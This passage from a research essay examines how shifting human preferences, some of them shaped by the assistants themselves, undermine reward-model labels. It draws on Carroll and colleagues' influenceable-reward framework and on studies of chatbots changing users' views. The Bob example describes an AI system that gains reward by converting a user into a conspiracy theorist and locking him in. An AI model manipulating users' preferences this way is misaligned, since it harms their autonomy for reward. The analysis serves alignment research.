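Test designers can favour a method without intending to. In the synthetic test by Son and colleagues, the best window for a rival method that discards old labels was 33 steps, almost exactly the length of the final stable period. In their tests with a sudden switch from helpfulness to safety, they calculated the discount factor from the date of the switch, which a developer with real data wouldn't know. The choice of drift can also favour a method. Discounting by date did well when everyone's preferences changed together. In PEARL's tests, where only some users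 changed, methods that learned only from a sliding window of recent data barely beat random choice.

HorizonBench answers part of the objection with human data. The researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six preferences before a planned life event and again about two weeks after it. After 17.5% of the 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The 15% in the simulation comes from this estimate. However, this definition would also count large movements caused by careless rating. Li and colleagues also used the data only to set how often and how much preferences change, while a language model decided what each event would make the user want.

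Simulations are still useful for learning how a system responds to a given change, because the designer does not choose the response. In HorizonBench, supplying only the relevant conversations failed to help, and the benchmark's design did not guarantee that result. Likewise, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy chose the inversion, but that choice alone did not guarantee that an updating model would do worse than chance. Such results show that a method fails if preferences change in a particular way, but separate evidence is needed on how preferences do change. The best available measurements, from votes on frozen chatbots, show rising standards and a fairly steady ranking, which is very different from a full inversion.

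The objection applies fully to the calculation with d(1 − 0.2d), which involves no actual system whose behavior could surprise anyone. The calculation is useful because it identifies the two quantities an experiment would have to measure: the share of the old gain that remains, and the reduction in gold reward from whatever the policy exploits.

### A test with two gold models

A direct test needs two gold models, A and B, and a date on which B replaces A. As far as possible, they should differ only because preferences changed. PairRM and ArmoRM would be a poor choice because they are different systems that disagree for many reasons. It would be better to train both models from the same base model on the same answer pairs. A would be trained on labels that people gave those pairs several years ago, and B on labels that a comparable panel gives them today.

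Two gold models would disagree somewhat even without drift, because labels are noisy. The experiment therefore needs a control, B2, trained on a second set of labels that the same panel gives about a week later. Differences between B and B2 show how much disagreement to expect from noise alone.

The first half of the experiment would go as follows:

1. Before the switch, A labels pairs of the policy's answers, and the experimenters train a proxy on those labels.
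2. They optimize the policy against the proxy with best-of-n and, separately, with PPO, and save its answers at each stage.
3. A, B and B2 all score the saved answers, which gives three curves for the same policy.

If B's curve is lower than A's but has the same shape and peaks in the same place, drift has reduced the gain without changing when to stop optimizing. If B's curve peaks earlier than A's, and by more than B and B2 differ, people have probably come to dislike something the policy exploits. The experimenters can then look for that feature using pairs of answers that differ in only one respect. Anyone who kept the answers from an earlier gold-model experiment could compare the curves by rescoring those answers with a second gold model, without training a new policy.

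The second half would test remedies. After the switch, B would label new answers from the optimized policy. The experimenters would train one proxy on the new labels alone, one on all labels equally, and one on all labels with less weight on older ones. They would then optimize a policy against each proxy and score it with B. For comparison, A should label the same new answers. New answers improve a proxy even when preferences stay the same, and A's labels would help separate that benefit from the benefit of up-to-date preferences.

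Locating a peak takes a lot of data because the curve is nearly flat there. In the illustration, the gain at the new peak is only 0.056 higher than at the old stopping point. If gold scores have a variance of one and the scores at the two points are independent, detecting that difference reliably takes roughly 5,000 prompts. Using the same prompts at both points should reduce that number. The experimenters should also find the peak on one half of the prompts and measure the gain on the other half, so that luck in choosing the peak doesn't inflate the measured gain.

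## When the models change what people prefer

A test with an old and a new gold model assumes that preferences change for everyone at once. Under that assumption, there is one set of current preferences at any time, and relabelling can recover it. The assumption fails when the models being compared change their own users' preferences. Two people who judge the same pair of answers at the same time may then disagree because they have been using different assistants, so the standard for grading a model depends partly on how that model has changed its users' preferences.

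### Three panels and no mistakes

Suppose assistant A answers warmly and assistant B answers bluntly. A developer recruits 3,000 people who have used neither and randomly divides them into three panels. The first panel compares the two assistants' answers immediately, the second after using A for a month, and the third after using B for a month.

| Panel | Prefer A | Prefer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
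| Before using either | 45% | 55% | B |
| After using A | 60% | 40% | A |
| After using B | 35% | 65% | B |

Everyone reported their preference accurately, so no label is wrong. Yet A wins on the labels from its own users, and B wins on the other two sets. A reward model that always scored A's answer higher would be 45%, 60% or 35% accurate, depending on which panel's labels the developer stored.

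The disagreement would remain even with more careful annotators, and the judges are already people, so it can't be fixed by replacing language-model judges. Pooling the labels doesn't help either, because the result then depends on how many people use each assistant. If a share s of the public uses A and everyone else uses B, the share who prefer A is 0.35 + 0.25s. A wins a vote among all users only if more than 60% of them use it, so an advertising campaign could change the winner without any change to the assistants' answers. Chatbot Arena's voting records can't be used to detect such an effect, because they don't show which assistants a voter had used.

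The developer could instead measure the share of users who prefer the assistant they have, which is 60% for A and 65% for B. But if A's makers raised its share to 70% by changing users' tastes, A would overtake B even though its answers were no better by users' original standards.

### A reward function for each state of mind

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal language for this problem. The usual model of sequential decisions, a Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function,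 and an action can change θ as well as the situation. Over H steps, the total reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where s is the situation and a the action. The formula leaves open which θ should score each step. In the three-panel example, θ has one typical value before use, another after using A and another after using B.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can at each step show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to normal. No policy is best for both versions of Bob, because he scores this content at −100 and never wants to see it when he is normal, but scores it at +100 and always wants to see it once converted.

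If we score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, the first showing gets a reward of -100 and each later one gets +100. The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead will change his preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, influence becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead.

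A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait, for instance, raises a user's engagement now but erodes their trust later, so a recommender that optimizes only for the next step will always choose it.

Grading by final preferences gives the system even more freedom to influence Bob. The converted Bob approves of the whole process, including the first showing, and his earlier objections don't affect the grade, so the system is rewarded for converting him in a single step.

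Grading by initial preferences protects Bob if he starts out normal, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one and steers him back if he happens to recover. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Grading this way is also too restrictive, because it penalizes any help that a person would come to value only after changing their mind. It doesn't rule out influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences urges him into poetry and keeps him there, even though the reward is −10 per step by his new standards.

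The paper compares eight notions of alignment in all.

| Notion | Preferences that grade each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Permits any influence that the changed person approves of |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Locks people in, and can still push them away from where they started |
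| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve on that path, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
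| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each of which must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", is the authors' own proposal. It allows influence when every version of the person agrees that they are better off. Of the policies that pass this test, it accepts only those that cannot be improved for one version without making another worse off. In Bob's case it permits only inaction, because his normal self objects to conversion.

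Developers often apply one of these notions without deciding to. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to real-time reward. Standard RLHF resembles final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when a flattering or authoritative answer may already have persuaded them. It also resembles myopic reward, because it usually deals with one answer at a time. By the same reasoning, developers who evaluate a model with frozen labels collected before anyone used it are judging it by initial preferences.

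Researchers can't identify the right notion from the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues show that another story with the same structure as Bob's can make the influence look welcome. They also assume that every reward function is known, along with how one turns into another. In practice, researchers have to measure both.

### Experiments on people

Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence as the difference between how a person's preferences develop and how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Experimenters estimate this difference with a control group.

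The experiment most like the three panels is about moral judgment. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from total consequences. The final sample of 124 people first judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone again.

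The groups were alike at the start. Right after the conversations, those who had talked to the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based judgment, and the other group scored 0.98 higher on outcome-based judgment. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. About 40% of the first difference and a quarter of the second had gone, though the paper describes this as "only slight decay". Some of the remaining difference may be due to memory, since participants saw the same dilemmas each time.

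In a second experiment, with 274 people, Lyu and colleagues added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Each chatbot moved people towards its own principle by about 0.7 standard deviations or slightly more. The researchers also asked about 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination, which the chatbots had not been set up to discuss. They estimate that the rule-based chatbot reduced agreement with ten of these policies by strengthening rule-based judgment. This estimate is less certain than the main result because it assumes that the change in moral judgment caused the change in policy views. If it is right, conversations on one subject could change people's preferences on another.

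Lyu and colleagues designed their chatbots to take sides. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) instead tested six widely used models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, as ordinary discussion partners. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to a model and to one of 12 topics, which together covered 65 policy proposals. Three quarters discussed their topic, and the rest talked to the model about travel. About 44% of those who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views. The average size of the change, in either direction, was 0.94 points on a ten-point scale for questions about US politics and 1.30 for questions about chatbots. These averages include the usual noise in repeated ratings.

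The chatbot questions, which make up 34 of the 65 proposals, matter for preference labels because they concern how a chatbot ought to behave. One proposal is that chatbots should be "predictable and inoffensive by default", and an annotator's view of that norm could easily determine a safety label. A benchmark's organizers might therefore get different labels from annotators who had recently discussed such norms with a chatbot.

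Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models' effects. An experiment that only compared the models with one another would have found almost nothing and could have missed their shared influence, which comparison with the travel group revealed. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found a similar pattern among 992 people who asked language models for advice every day for five days, some using a personalised model and others not. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use of either version, but personalisation did affect people's attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information.

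Talking to an AI can also change whether people prefer to talk to an AI or a person. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then assigned them partners largely at random for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

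This gap of almost 25 points arose mainly because the share choosing an AI fell by about 17 points in the human group, while it hardly changed overall in the AI group. According to the group sizes in the paper, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen an AI beforehand. People found the human strangers far less judgmental than they had expected, which may explain the fall. The comparison over time is rough, because the earlier question was about a past experience and the later one about a future experience. But without the earlier answers, a reader would probably attribute the whole gap to the AI.

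The same paper reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose to discuss personal matters with an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned personal topics, and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those free to choose their topics. It hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics (20.2% to 19.0%), so what people talked about mattered more than daily use. However, the groups differed at the start by more than chance would usually produce. The team had enrolled 2,539 people and excluded or lost all but 981, which may have made the groups less comparable. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how preferences would have changed without it.

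### A changed answer without a changed preference

People can change their answer to a labelling question without changing what they want. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) produced this effect on purpose in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught people the scoring rules of a simple driving game, in which each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. They then showed them pairs of short paths and asked which was better.

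Suppose two paths begin at the same place and last three moves. The first collects two coins and ends ten moves from the goal, while the second collects none and ends four moves away. The first has the higher score so far, −1 against −3, but the second would have the higher final score if the player finished each by the shortest route, 43 against 39. A player who knows the rules perfectly could choose either path, depending on what they think the question means.

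Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that they could shift this choice. In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, showing people a number for one of the two criteria moved them towards that criterion, although nobody told them to use it. Training people to apply a criterion also worked, with ten people per group. The training still had an effect in a different game for score so far, but not for quality of play. Changing only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", had a small but significant effect with nine people per group. In a game with random teleports, a rewording meant to promote one criterion significantly moved people towards another. The groups were small, and choosing a path is unlike judging a chatbot's answer. But the scoring rules never changed, so the experiments do separate stated preferences from the values behind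 them.

A chatbot might have a similar effect. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that annotators understand "helpful" in different ways, for example as informative or as emotionally supportive. After a month with a warm assistant, someone might start to use the word to mean emotionally supportive. Their labels would change even though they valued information and support as much as before. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal this, because they would apply the new meaning consistently. The experimenter would have to ask what they took the word to mean.

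An experimenter can test whether a preference has really changed by asking again after a delay, with the assistant absent and the question reworded. Ghafouri and colleagues add that a genuine preference should predict people's behavior and fit with their related attitudes. Most studies of influence apply only some of these tests. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used the same attitude scale before and immediately after the conversation, so its comparison can't separate a lasting change from a passing one. The two-week follow-up by Lyu and colleagues is better evidence of a lasting change. Shi and colleagues asked people which partner they would choose but did not track whom they turned to in daily life.

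### Influence that a person would endorse

Lyu and colleagues take the two-week effect as a sign that people had internalized the chatbot's arguments. They may be right, but a lasting change may still be unwelcome, because people can internalize a view that they would earlier have refused to be talked into.

In the three-panel example, A's users might have come to prefer warm replies because they noticed they practised more after reading one. They would have learned something about what helps them, and most would probably be glad of it. They might instead have come to depend on flattery. In both cases, 60% of them would pick A's answer, and the stored labels would be identical.

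*DeliberationBench* tries to tell these cases apart by comparing a model's influence with that of deliberative polling, a process many people consider fair. In a deliberative poll, randomly selected citizens state their views, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question competing experts and then state their views again. Hewitt and colleagues found that proposals that gained support in four earlier polls also tended to gain support after conversations with language models. They found no sign of this relation in the travel group.

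The shared direction is mildly reassuring, but two processes can move opinion the same way for different reasons. The spread of opinions had narrowed in the polls but widened slightly in the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may tell people what they want to hear, though they did not test this. They also note that a model could do better than a poll, in which case departing from the poll's result would not be a fault. Poll results can also go out of date, and the team left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll.

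Asking people whether they endorse the change is more direct, but their answer depends on when they are asked. The converted Bob endorses his conversion, though he would have been appalled by it beforehand. Researchers could ask people before the month begins whether they would accept an assistant that gave them a stronger taste for warm replies. Afterwards, they could tell people what the assistant had done and ask whether they wanted to keep the new taste. If people agree both times, there is little to object to. If they agree only afterwards, their earlier and later judgments conflict, and the researchers have no neutral way to choose between them.

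### Controlling for exposure

Collecting labels before anyone has used the models under comparison prevents those models from shaping the labels. But it means grading the models by people's initial preferences, and people may not know what they want from an assistant until they have used one for a while. No benchmark can rely for long on labelers who haven't used the models. People who have never used any assistant are also becoming an unusual group, so labelers will usually have to be people who have used other assistants but not the ones being compared.

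Going back to the same people makes early labels more useful. In 2023, participants in the PRISM project wrote down how they wanted an AI to behave. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 530 of them saw their old answers, said whether these still represented their preferences, and could edit them. This method records the changes that people recognise, but it may understate change because seeing an old answer can encourage people to stand by it. Without random assignment, such a study can't show whether AI systems caused a given edit.

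Randomly assigning users to assistants can show whether an assistant changed their preferences. Users normally choose their own assistants, so a survey of one assistant's users would mix its influence with the tastes that led them to choose it. In the study by Shi and colleagues, for example, people on average rated support from an AI above support from a human only if they had wanted an AI in the first place.

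A good design would measure everyone's preferences, assign each person to use A, B or neither, and measure again after a month. Suppose the share who prefer A rises from 45% to 48% in the panel that used neither. Ordinary drift then accounts for 3 points, so A shifted preferences towards itself by 12 points rather than 15, and B did so by 13 rather than 10. About 60 people in each panel would usually be enough to detect a difference between 60% and 35%. To detect a difference of 5 points, the developer would need roughly 1,600 in each.

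Even a large trial like this has limits. The effects of a month's use may differ from those of years of use, and people who find their assigned assistant annoying may drop out. The panels also include people who would never have chosen A, so the average effect may differ from A's effect on its actual customers. People in the panel that used neither assistant still live among users and read what they write, so the assistants may affect them indirectly.

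Organizers can also report a reward model's accuracy separately for each level of exposure. For the reward model that always favours A, they would publish 45%, 60% and 35% instead of a single average that depends on the mix of annotators. Finer categories could show whether an effect grows with use. But if annotators report their own use of an assistant, heavy users may differ from light users for reasons unrelated to the assistant's influence. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) instead randomly assigned people to versions of an AI that sought or avoided a relationship with them, at several strengths, and followed their preferences over 20 daily sessions.

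Separate figures are most useful when the same reward model is more accurate on all three panels, because a developer can then choose it without deciding whose preferences count. This is likely for checkable questions, such as whether code runs. The panels disagree about warm and blunt replies, and more labelling will not settle which panel to follow. Using the panel that has tried neither assistant prevents A and B from gaining by changing what their users prefer, but it relies on people with no experience of either. Experienced users have to live with the answers, but following them also rewards whatever made them like the assistant they have. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive answer. They suggest aiming for trade-offs that people find acceptable, as people already do when they help friends whose wishes change.
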